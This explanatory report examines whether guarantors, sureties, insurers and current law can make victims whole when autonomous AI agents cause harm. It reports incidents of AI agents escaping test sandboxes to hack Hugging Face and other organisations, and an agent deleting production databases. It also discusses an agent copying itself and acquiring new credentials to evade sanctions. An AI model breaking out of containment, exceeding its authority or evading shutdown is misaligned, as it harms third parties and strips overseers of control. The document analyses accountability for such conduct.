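# Whether a human guarantor can answer for an autonomous AI's future harms

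## What does it mean to answer for an AI's future harms?

A guarantor is a person or company that promises to answer for harm or default by another. Parents co-sign leases for students, and insurance companies guarantee the work of building contractors. Some companies now make such promises about AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as sending payments or editing files, with little supervision. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that suppliers of generative AI already offer to indemnify their customers, and cites a 2023 commitment by Microsoft.

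Suppose a freight company with $20 million in assets uses an AI agent to book cargo, sign contracts and move money. The company promises in writing to pay for any damage the agent does to anyone next year. In August, while clearing a backlog, the agent begins sending faulty instructions to a booking system that several ports share. The company switches the agent off, but a subcontractor has installed a copy on servers the company can't access, and that copy keeps sending faulty instructions. Cargo spoils, factories run out of parts, and losses reach $2 billion by November. The company sells everything it owns, which is enough to pay its victims one cent for each dollar they lost.

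The example is fictional, but smaller accidents have happened. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted production databases, the live records a business runs on, at a firm called PocketOS Software. In *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, Salangsang (2026) uses the incident to open a discussion of insurance cover. *The Agent Economy* (2026) considers a much larger harm, in which a trading agent's strategy crashes a market and costs investors billions.

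In the language of guarantees, the freight company is the guarantor. The agent is in the position of the principal, the party whose conduct or debt the guarantor answers for. The ports and cargo owners are the obligees, the people to whom the company owes its promise. Writers on AI agents often use "principal" for the person who instructs an agent, which is nearly the reverse. From here on, this report uses the word in its suretyship sense.

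### Who pays first, and who loses in the end

"Guarantee" has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech. Singapore Law Watch's *The Law of Guarantees* describes it as a promise by A to B to pay if C is liable to B and fails to pay. A is then a surety, and owes nothing if C owes nothing. Someone who gives an indemnity promises to hold the other party harmless, and must pay even if nobody else is liable.

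A building dispute in Malibu, decided by the Supreme Court of California in *Cates Construction, Inc. v. Talbot Partners* (1999), shows how a suretyship works. A developer called Talbot hired the builder Cates to put up condominiums in eight months and required a bond, which is a written promise to pay up to a fixed sum if a stated condition is not met. Transamerica, an insurance company, acted as surety and promised to pay up to $3.9 million if Cates did not perform the contract promptly and faithfully. Cates agreed in writing to repay whatever Transamerica paid out in good faith. Cates missed the deadline and walked off the job, and the court held Transamerica liable for about $2.6 million that Talbot had lost through the delay.

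In theory, Cates should have borne that loss because, as the court described it, a surety only lends its credit and the risk stays with the principal. But Cates had gone out of business by March 1991, so Transamerica's right to recover the money (its recourse) was probably worth little. *The Distinction Between Suretyship and Insurance*, a law firm's explainer, notes that a surety loses money only when neither the principal nor anyone else who agreed to repay it can do so. An insurer collects a premium and bears the loss itself, with no right to recover it from its own customer.

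Strict liability and vicarious liability belong in the same comparison, although they are rules rather than promises, and courts apply them whether or not anyone has agreed to them. Under strict liability, a person pays for harm without proof of carelessness. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in their work.

| Arrangement | Who pays the victim first | Who bears the final loss |
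|---|---|---|
| Guarantee by a surety | The principal, or the surety once the principal defaults | The principal if it can repay the surety, otherwise the surety |
| Indemnity | Whoever gave the indemnity | The same party, unless someone else has agreed to repay it |
| Liability insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The insurer, which spreads the cost over its customers' premiums |
| Bond | The surety, or a fund set aside beforehand, up to the fixed sum | The principal if it can repay, otherwise the surety |
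| Strict liability | The person whom the rule makes liable | The same person, unless insured |
| Vicarious liability | The employer | Usually the employer, since employees seldom have the money |

In every row, the victims bear any losses left when the money runs out. Bonds make this explicit by capping what the surety must pay, however large the loss. FAR's *28.001 Definitions* (2026), part of the US government's purchasing rules, calls this cap the "penal sum".

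The freight company's promise can only work as an indemnity. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes how an AI system can cause harm without being legally responsible for it, so a promise to pay "if the agent is liable" would never require payment. The agent also owns nothing from which the company could recover its money. The company therefore pays first and bears the final loss, which is a worse position than that of Transamerica, whose agreement was with an initially solvent builder.

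Vicarious liability fits no better. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents in the common-law sense. Even when the agent is human, the person giving instructions does not answer for acts beyond the agent's real or apparent authority. Insurers have begun to cover roughly this kind of act by AI tools. In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small US firms that pays when an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope or acts without a required approval (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*).

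### What makes an agent autonomous

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and grade it on six levels. At the lowest level, a system does only what the human in charge dictates. In the middle, it handles most tasks alone but needs human input for critical decisions, and at the highest level it does everything without oversight. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the system's capability, so the same model could be set up to make payments with or without human approval.

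What matters to a guarantor seems to be whether a person approves the AI's actions or only observes them. If someone approves each consequential step, the guarantor can insist on a check before harm occurs, whereas an observer finds out afterwards. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) adds that as autonomy rises, actions become harder to reverse and failures harder to contain, so a company that gives its agent more freedom probably also increases the amount it may owe.

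An AI agent can cause serious harm without being fully autonomous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, treats agents with no human control as a future development, but an agent with authority to sign contracts overnight has enough autonomy to ruin a freight company by morning. Nobody can predict exactly what such an agent will do, but a guarantor can know the general kind of risk they are accepting. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that deployers should already know this kind of harm is possible, because in published incidents agents have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions.

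An agent's autonomy also doesn't determine whether the company can stop it. An agent that works all night unsupervised on the company's own server is highly autonomous, but anyone with the password can stop it. The subcontractor's copy may be no more autonomous than the original, yet the company has no way to switch it off.

### Five jobs a guarantee can do

The most obvious job of a guarantee is to compensate victims with money. How well it does this depends on what share of the loss it covers and how soon the money arrives. A guarantee can compensate victims without settling anything else. *Acting with AI* (2026) separates the question of who pays, which insurance handles, from the question of who is responsible and why.

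A guarantee can also make the guarantor careful, since a company that will pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. *The Agent Economy* treats this as a drawback, predicting that human sponsors who bear full liability for their agents will keep tight control and so limit what the agents can do. For victims, that control is a large part of the guarantee's purpose. Insurance can weaken this incentive, because a company whose insurer pays has less to lose by being careless (economists call this moral hazard). *Acting with AI* sees that danger in relying on insurance alone, and would tie liability to whether people verified the limits on an agent and checked its conduct while it ran.

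Construction sureties examine a contractor's finances and skill before they sign, and they write bonds with little expectation of loss, according to *Importance Of Surety Bonds* (2019). The price in the Malibu case was consistent with this, since Talbot paid $27,000 for its bonds, less than one per cent of the $3.9 million at stake. A contractor whom no surety will back loses the job, but only where the work requires a bond. Commercial insurers are now excluding AI from their policies, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), but this doesn't keep an agent off the market if its owner may run it uninsured.

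To recover control, a guarantor needs both a reason to intervene and the power to do so. Transamerica's bond gave it both. Once Cates defaulted, Transamerica could remedy the default, finish the building itself, or find another builder and fund the work. It started late, and the trial judge found that it never fully completed the contract. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans something comparable for software. It wants to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would have a reason to intervene because its money would be at risk, and it would be able to intervene through its technical access to the client's agents. A guarantor that has only signed a promise lacks that access.

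Finally, a guarantor gives people someone to blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could be held responsible for an atrocity committed by a military robot able to choose its own ends, because punishing the machine would be pointless and punishing a person who did not control it would be unfair. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, answer that a senior officer could accept "blank check" responsibility beforehand, much as a ship's captain answers for the crew. They argue that the officer's consent removes the unfairness. They also expect that an officer who faces punishment would work hard to make the robots behave, and they hold that nobody should deploy the robots if no officer will accept responsibility for them.

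It is doubtful that an officer's consent can make it fair to blame them, since they may have done nothing wrong. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, disputes the premise that AI creates a responsibility gap, arguing that it creates an abundance of responsibility. If so, the officer's signature matters less for providing someone to hold responsible than for settling which of several people must answer for the harm.

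Here, a guarantee is meaningful if it does a stated job to a stated degree. "We will pay every claim in full until total losses reach $20 million" is specific in this way, and the freight company could honour it if it kept its assets intact. "We can halt every running copy within an hour" is just as definite, and engineers could test it. The company instead promised to pay for whatever the agent does, with no stated limit, and it would leave 99 per cent of a $2 billion loss unpaid. That promise could be nearly worthless as compensation and still have been useful, because it may have made the company test its agent more thoroughly in the spring.

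### Too little money and too little reach

A guarantor has a shortfall of assets when the harm exceeds everything it can pay, including insurance, and the victims go uncompensated for the difference. The shortfall also weakens the incentive to take care, though less visibly. A company that can lose only its $20 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $20 million or $2 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. Screening suffers too, because a backer with a fixed maximum at stake has little reason to investigate losses above it. Adding another company's promise helps only up to the amount that company can pay. Harbor has raised $10 million, half of what the fictional freight company owns, and would need much larger insurers behind it to cover a loss in the billions. Cowbell sells its policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that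 no state fund pays customers' claims if the insurer fails.

Bankruptcy can also weaken a company's control over an AI agent, since shutting down a runaway agent costs money and a ruined company has neither the cash nor anything more to lose. Bankruptcy affects blame least, because people can hold a penniless director responsible as readily as a rich one.

A guarantor can also fail through lack of reach, when they cannot find, stop or correct the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how an agent under sanction might copy itself and acquire new credentials, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" abandon its debts and start again under a new name. It also considers agents with no identifiable human owner. A guarantor without reach cannot regain control of the agent, but one with enough money can still compensate those it harms, just as insurers pay for hurricane damage.

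Having money at stake can influence how a guarantor handles testing, limits on the agent's permissions and the decision to release it, because the guarantor still has a choice at those stages. Once the agent has escaped control, even a very careful guarantor may be unable to prevent harm. That makes screening more valuable, since a refusal to back the agent before release may be the last decision anyone can enforce. The less the guarantor could have done, the harder it is to defend blaming them, and Champagne and Tonkens's case then rests entirely on the consent given at the start.

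A guarantor who can't stop an AI also tends to end up unable to pay for all the harm, because the damage keeps growing. The freight company's losses ran at roughly $20 million a day for a hundred days. If it had been able to stop the subcontractor's copy on the first day, it could have paid everyone in full.

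## Who answers today when an AI agent causes harm?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents inside a sealed test environment. The attack lasted two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

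No guarantor seems to have promised to pay for what these agents did, so what happened afterward is a fair indication of what victims can get under ordinary law.

### What the companies admitted and what they paid

OpenAI's agents had other victims besides Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) names several of the organisations involved, including the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Agents also took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state alleges that some agents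 reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

Other developers have reported similar accidents. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Anthropic's models hacked at least three organisations during tests. Meta said that a "misconfiguration" let one of its models reach the internet and hack another company, and Google made a similar disclosure. The companies admitted that the break-ins happened and described them as unintended results of testing, but they did not admit that they owed anyone compensation.

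Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release full records of what the agents did and to commit $100 million worth of computing power, which Hugging Face's users would use to build cyber defences. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. No payment seems to have become public since. In August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and the research nonprofit METR published an independent one. OpenAI also said it was isolating its tests more strictly and adding monitoring. These steps may well protect future victims, but they don't reimburse Hugging Face. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026), the company that was hacked pays for the cleanup.

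### Two lawsuits that would not pay Hugging Face

Two lawsuits over the attack are now before the San Francisco Superior Court, and Hugging Face brought neither of them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, filed the first on 29 September against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. LASST doesn't own any of the computers involved, so it brought the claim through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which required it to show an injury of its own. LASST alleges that it was injured because its staff put aside dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack.

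LASST is asking the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents, and to award legal fees. It is not seeking damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting.

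Bonta filed the second suit on 16 November, against the same two defendants. The state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

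California wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, restitution, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two defendants would together owe $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions that the agents allegedly carried out, but about $400,000 if it counted only the 80 or so incidents of lost control.

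Hugging Face would probably receive none of this. Civil penalties go to public funds, and restitution returns money or property that a defendant improperly obtained, which doesn't include a victim's repair costs. Both suits are mainly attempts to make OpenAI more careful. Neither appears to have produced a ruling yet.

### What a victim would have to prove

A victim can seek compensation by suing for negligence, but must show that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss. Evidence that the defendant had warning signs can help show a lack of reasonable care. According to LASST's complaint, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), agents had reached the internet by 26 May. OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July.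 The attack on Hugging Face began about three days later. LASST also alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity.

If a court accepted that account, a negligence claim would look fairly strong, because a careful company would probably have kept the tests suspended until it understood how its agents had got out. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to leaving a tiger's cage unlocked, though he did not equate the models themselves with tigers.

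The claim is much weaker against a developer who was careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Under negligence law, a developer who took every reasonable precaution owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, and the victims bear those losses. A court could hold that running an agent nobody can control is itself careless. That argument would be stronger if the agent had a record of escapes than if it had behaved properly for a year.

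The type of loss matters too. American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss, meaning loss without physical injury or property damage. In the freight company example, the owners of the spoiled cargo could sue because they lost property, but the factories lost only income and might well get nothing, even if they proved the company was careless.

Under product liability law in most American states, a manufacturer is strictly liable when a defect in its product injures someone or damages their property. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a product. A lawsuit Florida filed against OpenAI in June, over harms the state attributes to ChatGPT, may help settle this. Its claims include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and the state seeks damages as well as penalties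 of up to $10,000 per violation. Even a clear win for Florida might not help Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it ran on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing.

### Hacking without a hacker's intent

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would probably have started with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 40-year-old federal law against knowingly accessing a computer without authorisation. The word "knowingly" makes the law hard to apply when an AI agent breaks in. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker there was no indication that any company had directed its agents to enter another network, and he thought it would be "pretty hard" to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that runs it.

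Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, was more open to a prosecution and said the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The Act punishes people who recklessly damage a computer only if they accessed it intentionally, so Raj's objection still seems to apply. Prosecutors don't appear eager to bring such a case. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to senators in September that the bureau would pursue people who build models in order to commit crimes. That would exclude all four companies, if their own accounts of what happened are accurate.

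The same problem affects civil claims. Federal law and California's anti-hacking law both let victims of a break-in sue for losses, but California's law requires that the defendant acted knowingly. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST has tried to meet this requirement with evidence that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the attack. This may not be enough, because knowing that agents have escaped is different from knowing that they are about to enter a particular company's servers.

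### California's rule against blaming the AI

LASST also relies on a newer California law, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this law, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

AB 316 is most useful in a negligence case. Without it, a developer might concede that its testing was sloppy but argue that the agent's own decision to attack was the real cause of the damage. The law rules that argument out. The developer can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault.

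AB 316 is less clearly helpful for the hacking claim. The law removes a defence, but the claimant must prove knowledge before the defendant needs a defence. OpenAI could deny knowledge without blaming the AI. LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible because it both developed and deployed the agents, and a court will have to decide whether that answers a denial of knowledge.

AB 316 prevents a company from escaping liability merely because its agent was autonomous. It doesn't make anyone liable for harm that careful people couldn't have prevented. It covers developers, modifiers and users, but doesn't divide liability among them.

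### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has gone further for people harmed by defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts can consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

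Most claimants might be unable to prove a defect inside an AI model, so the directive eases the burden of proof. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. Property used exclusively for work doesn't count, and neither does data used professionally. A family whose defective AI assistant deletes its photographs could have a claim, but Hugging Face, the ports and the factories would not. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

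A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. AI developers will presumably try to use this defence, arguing that nobody could have predicted what a particular agent would do. That is harder to argue after the incidents of 2026, at least for agents that exceed their instructions, because the developers themselves have published accounts of such behaviour.

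### How contracts move the loss

Unlike the victims discussed so far, a business that uses an AI agent has a contract with its supplier, which usually limits what the supplier owes. Such contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months and exclude indirect losses such as missed profits. Under such a cap, if the freight company paid $200,000 a year for its agent, it could recover at most $200,000 of the $2 billion in damage.

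The indemnities that suppliers offer tend to cover narrower risks. Microsoft's 2023 commitment protects customers against claims that the AI's output infringes copyright, but only if they used the product's built-in filters. An indemnity like this would not cover spoiled cargo. Some contracts also require the customer to cover claims that outsiders bring against the supplier because of how the customer used the product. The freight company could then have to pay the developer's legal bills as well as its own.

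A liability cap binds only the parties who agreed to it. The ports never signed the freight company's contract, so they can sue the developer for the full loss if they can prove negligence. Courts may also refuse to enforce a cap, for example when the party it protects caused the harm wilfully. In Europe, a contract can't limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the new directive.

Anthropic has warned investors about this risk. In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, it said that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Its agents can keep deep access to a customer's systems and run for days at a time, and they could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. Anthropic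 also listed legal questions that it considers open:

- whether the law will treat AI systems like online platforms, which have some protection in the US from liability for what users post
- whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else
- when, if ever, an agent's action legally binds the person or organisation that deployed it

The passage shows that a leading developer was unwilling to assure investors that its caps would hold, though it had good reason to want them to. It isn't a forecast that the caps will fail, because companies list nearly everything that could go wrong in these warnings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits.

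### Developers, users and the doubt about innocent users

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, suggested at a Reuters event in Austin in September that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct AI agents. He rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" on their own. He was less sure about a tool that behaves unexpectedly, and asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result they did not foresee.

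That doubt doesn't arise in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI both built and used the agents. The freight company's case is harder because the company chose to let its agent work unsupervised, but didn't train the model and may have had no way to discover the fault. If the user is innocent, Ferguson's approach points towards the developer, but the developer may be innocent too if it tested the agent properly. His remarks also don't bind the courts that would hear a claim for compensation.

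Many lawyers and commentators find the law unsettled. In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody is quite sure who is liable when an agent hacks a company without instructions. Sid Mody, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, expects that the case law "can go a bunch of different ways". Congress could also intervene. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it.

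Ferguson and the doubtful lawyers may disagree less than they seem to. Ferguson was talking about who the defendant should be, and in most cases there is an obvious candidate. The lawyers' doubts are mostly about what a claimant must prove against that defendant, since a developer can be the right company to sue and still not be found liable.

### Which harms already have someone to answer for them

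The law already deals reasonably well with deliberate misuse and clear carelessness. It is weakest where everyone behaved sensibly or where the victims lost only income.

| Harm | Who answers today | What the victim may still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime | That person | Everything, if the person has no money or nobody can find them |
| A careless test or deployment damages a stranger's property | The developer or the company using the agent | The whole claim, if the victim can't prove carelessness |
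| A defective AI product injures someone in the EU, or destroys their private property or data | The manufacturer, without proof of carelessness | The whole claim, if nobody could have discovered the defect |
| An agent damages the business of the customer using it | The supplier, usually up to a cap | Everything above the cap |
| An agent costs strangers income but damages no property | Often nobody | Usually the whole loss |
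| An agent harms a business although everyone took reasonable care | Probably nobody, unless a court applies strict liability | The whole loss |

A voluntary guarantee would add most in the last two rows. The freight company's promise works as an indemnity, so the factories could claim under it even if they had no case in negligence, but they would still share $20 million with everyone else.

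## Does surety law work when the one guaranteed cannot owe anything?

English law on promises like the freight company's still rests partly on the Statute of Frauds 1677. Under section 4, no one can sue on a promise to answer for the "debt default or miscarriages" of another person unless the promise is in writing and signed. Parliament wanted to stop people from lying in court about promises nobody had made.

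The rule covers a guarantor's promise to answer for another person's torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) as well as for broken contracts, according to vLex's *Formalities*. In *Kirkham v Marter* (1819), an English court applied the statute to a father's promise to pay for a horse that his son had taken without permission and ridden to death.

Businesses still lose claims because of this rule. The trade magazine Building describes a case in which Actionstrength supplied workers to a contractor, Inglen, on a project for the glassmaker Saint-Gobain. Actionstrength said that Saint-Gobain had promised orally to make sure it was paid. Inglen became insolvent owing £1.3 million, and Saint-Gobain avoided paying by relying on the statute.

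A debt, default or miscarriage can occur only if a person already owed a duty. An AI agent can wipe out a port's bookings, but it has no legal duties to breach.

### How the law protects a surety

Suppose a bank lends a builder $1 million, secured by a mortgage on the builder's warehouse, and the builder's sister stands surety. When the loan falls due, she can ask a court to make the builder pay it (exoneration). If she pays the bank herself, the builder must repay her (reimbursement). If the builder doesn't, she can take over the bank's rights and enforce the mortgage (subrogation). Justia's *Position Of Sureties* (2010) sets out California's version of these rights. All three are rights against the principal (here, the builder) or the principal's property, so they are worth little if the principal has no money and nothing if the principal is software.

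A surety also has some protection if the other two parties change the deal. In *Holme v Brunskill* (1877), a surety had promised that a tenant farmer would return a flock of sheep in good condition when the lease ended. The landlord and the tenant later agreed, without asking the surety, that the tenant would give up one field in return for a lower rent. The flock came back depleted and the landlord sued. A jury thought losing the field had made no real difference, but the Court of Appeal released the surety. It held that the surety must be "the sole judge" of whether to stay liable after a change, unless the change is obviously trivial or can only help the surety.

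Much American law is now less strict with creditors who change the original obligation. Under the Restatement (Third) of Suretyship and Guaranty, an influential 1996 summary of the law, a change releases the surety completely only if it amounts to a new contract or creates "fundamentally different risks". Otherwise, the surety's debt falls by the loss the change caused the surety (vLex's *Discharge of Guarantor by Modification of Obligation*). The court in Cetient's *Will H Hall & Son, Inc v. Ace Masonry Construction, Inc* described this as a move away from the traditional rule of complete discharge. California's code still releases a surety if the creditor alters the original obligation "in any respect" without the surety's consent (Casemine's *Cal. Civil Code § 2819*).

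### Why a performance bond is cheap

Surety companies also protect themselves before they sign. A contractor's character and resources at the outset often determine how the relationship turns out, according to a primer on FindLaw. An underwriter typically reads several years of the contractor's accounts and checks its bank credit, its current workload, and whether it has finished jobs of similar size. The contractor then signs a counter-indemnity, a promise to repay whatever the surety pays out. Its owners often sign too, which puts their homes and savings at risk. The bond also caps what the surety can lose.

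The Malibu bonds, which cost $27,000 for $3.9 million of cover, give a rough idea of what recourse is worth. A surety that charged that price and recovered nothing from its contractors would lose money if more than about one in 144 of them defaulted for the full amount, even before running costs. If it recovered 80 per cent of each payment, it would break even at about one such default in 29.

A surety for an AI agent would be unable to recover its losses from the agent, which can't sign a counter-indemnity and has nothing to repay with. An agent is also harder to vet than a contractor with twenty finished buildings, because its good record may belong to a model that its developer has since replaced. Only the cap on the surety's liability works as well as before, because it depends on what the surety promises and not on the agent.

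A surety could avoid this problem by guaranteeing the freight company instead of the agent. The company is a legal person with duties and $20 million in assets, so suretyship works normally. But the surety would owe only what the company owes, which may be nothing if the company was careful or the victims lost only income. The guarantee therefore adds money only where the company is already liable.

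### What happens when the principal is a child

Courts have dealt before with principals who couldn't owe anything. Under the Infants Relief Act 1874, most loans and credit sales to minors (then anyone under 21) in England were "absolutely void", so lenders asked an adult to guarantee the debt.

In *Coutts v Browne-Lecky* (1946), two adults had guaranteed a minor's bank overdraft. The judge, Oliver J, held that the adults owed nothing. A guarantor answers for somebody else's debt, default or miscarriage, and there was none because the loan was void. An Indian court raised the same difficulty in a case on Indian Kanoon, asking how a minor could "default" when the law had never obliged the minor to pay.

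Fifteen years later, the Court of Appeal avoided the result in *Coutts* in *Yeoman Credit Ltd. v. Latter* (1961). A finance company had supplied a car on hire purchase to Terry Latter, who was under 21, for about £669. Latter paid a deposit of £55 10s. and none of the 48 monthly instalments, so the company took the car back and sold it for £430. It claimed £182 8s. from Clifford Owen, an adult who had signed a form headed "Hire-purchase indemnity and undertaking". The county court judge had decided that the form was really a guarantee and that it failed along with Latter's contract.

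The Court of Appeal disagreed because Owen had promised to protect the company against any loss on the deal, whether or not Latter broke the agreement. Holroyd Pearce LJ tested this by imagining that Latter had paid half the price and then lawfully returned the car. If the car's sale had left the company £100 short, Owen would have owed that £100 even though Latter owed nothing. A guarantor can't normally owe more than the principal does, so Owen's promise had to be an indemnity, which could be enforced without a valid underlying debt.

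Harman LJ called the distinction "a most barren controversy". He also gave a more practical reason for holding Owen to the promise. Everyone had known that Latter's signature did not bind him, so the transaction was a sham unless they meant Owen's promise to stand alone. Davies LJ doubted this because the company had pursued Latter for the money. Parliament later removed the problem for minors through the Minors' Contracts Act 1987, under which a guarantee no longer fails merely because the principal was too young to be bound.

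American law reached a similar result much earlier. In *Winn v. Sanford*, a nineteenth-century Massachusetts court held that when a surety backs a principal who is legally unable to make a contract, the surety's promise is "not purely accessorial", meaning that it doesn't depend entirely on the principal's. Fraud or illegality would still release the surety, but the principal's incapacity would not. Louisiana's code likewise lets a surety raise any defence the principal has except incapacity and bankruptcy (Louisiana Legislature's *Defenses available to surety* (1987)).

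The American rule may not carry over directly to AI, because an AI agent is further from being a debtor than a child is. A minor is a legal person who can own property and will grow up. California's *Civil Code section 2810*, as published by Public.Law, makes a surety liable despite the principal's "mere personal disability", but a court might find that this doesn't cover an AI agent, since the agent isn't a person. The same section binds a surety who knew from the start that the principal had a defence. Anyone who guarantees an AI presumably knows that it can't owe money, so a victim would have a decent argument that the guarantor is liable. That argument is untested, though, and a guarantor with millions at stake would have good reason to fight it.

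A company that wants its promise to work should therefore write an indemnity. The freight company might say that it will pay for any loss its booking agent causes to a port or cargo owner, up to $20 million in total, whether or not anyone is legally liable for that loss. That last clause matters more than the document's heading, because courts look at what a document does. They would have ignored the word "indemnity" on Owen's form if the terms had amounted to a guarantee. Because the ports and cargo owners have given nothing in return for the promise, an English company should also make it by deed, a formal document that makes such a promise binding.

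A company can also give an indemnity by accident. The Statute of Frauds doesn't cover indemnities, so in principle they needn't be in writing. In *Lakeman v Mountstephen* (1874), a builder hesitated to start work on a sewer because the local board of health might not pay. Lakeman told him to go ahead "and I will see you paid". The House of Lords held that a jury could treat this as Lakeman's own obligation, since "until there is a principal debtor there can be no suretyship". A manager who uses similar words to persuade a port to connect to an AI agent could commit the company in the same way.

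This certainty requires the guarantor to give up most of a surety's protections. Owen had no automatic right to take over the finance company's claims, which would have been useless against Latter anyway. The freight company would be slightly better off because others helped cause its loss, so it might recover something from the subcontractor that installed the second copy or from a careless developer. Someone who guarantees an AI has no recourse beyond such claims.

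### If the developer retrains the model

Retraining is common, but surety law was not designed for it. Suppose a bank guarantees a freight company's obligations to a port, up to $5 million. The company's contract with the port allows it to connect version 4 of a booking agent, which the bank's engineers tested in January. In June the developer releases version 5, a retrained model. Without asking the bank, the company and the port agree in writing to use it. In August the agent causes $3 million of damage, which the company is liable for under the contract but can't pay.

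In England the bank would probably owe nothing. The company and the port changed the contract without its consent, and it is hard to see how anyone could show, without an investigation, that a retrained model was no riskier than the old one. A better average safety score wouldn't be enough, since version 5 could have fewer accidents overall and still fail in a new way. Landlords have lost guarantees over more ordinary changes. Out-Law reports on a shop that a subsidiary of WH Smith rented in 1981. In 1987 the landlord at the time allowed the tenant to build a garden centre there, without making the guarantor a party to the licence. When the tenant collapsed in 2011, the new landlord found that the guarantee no longer applied.

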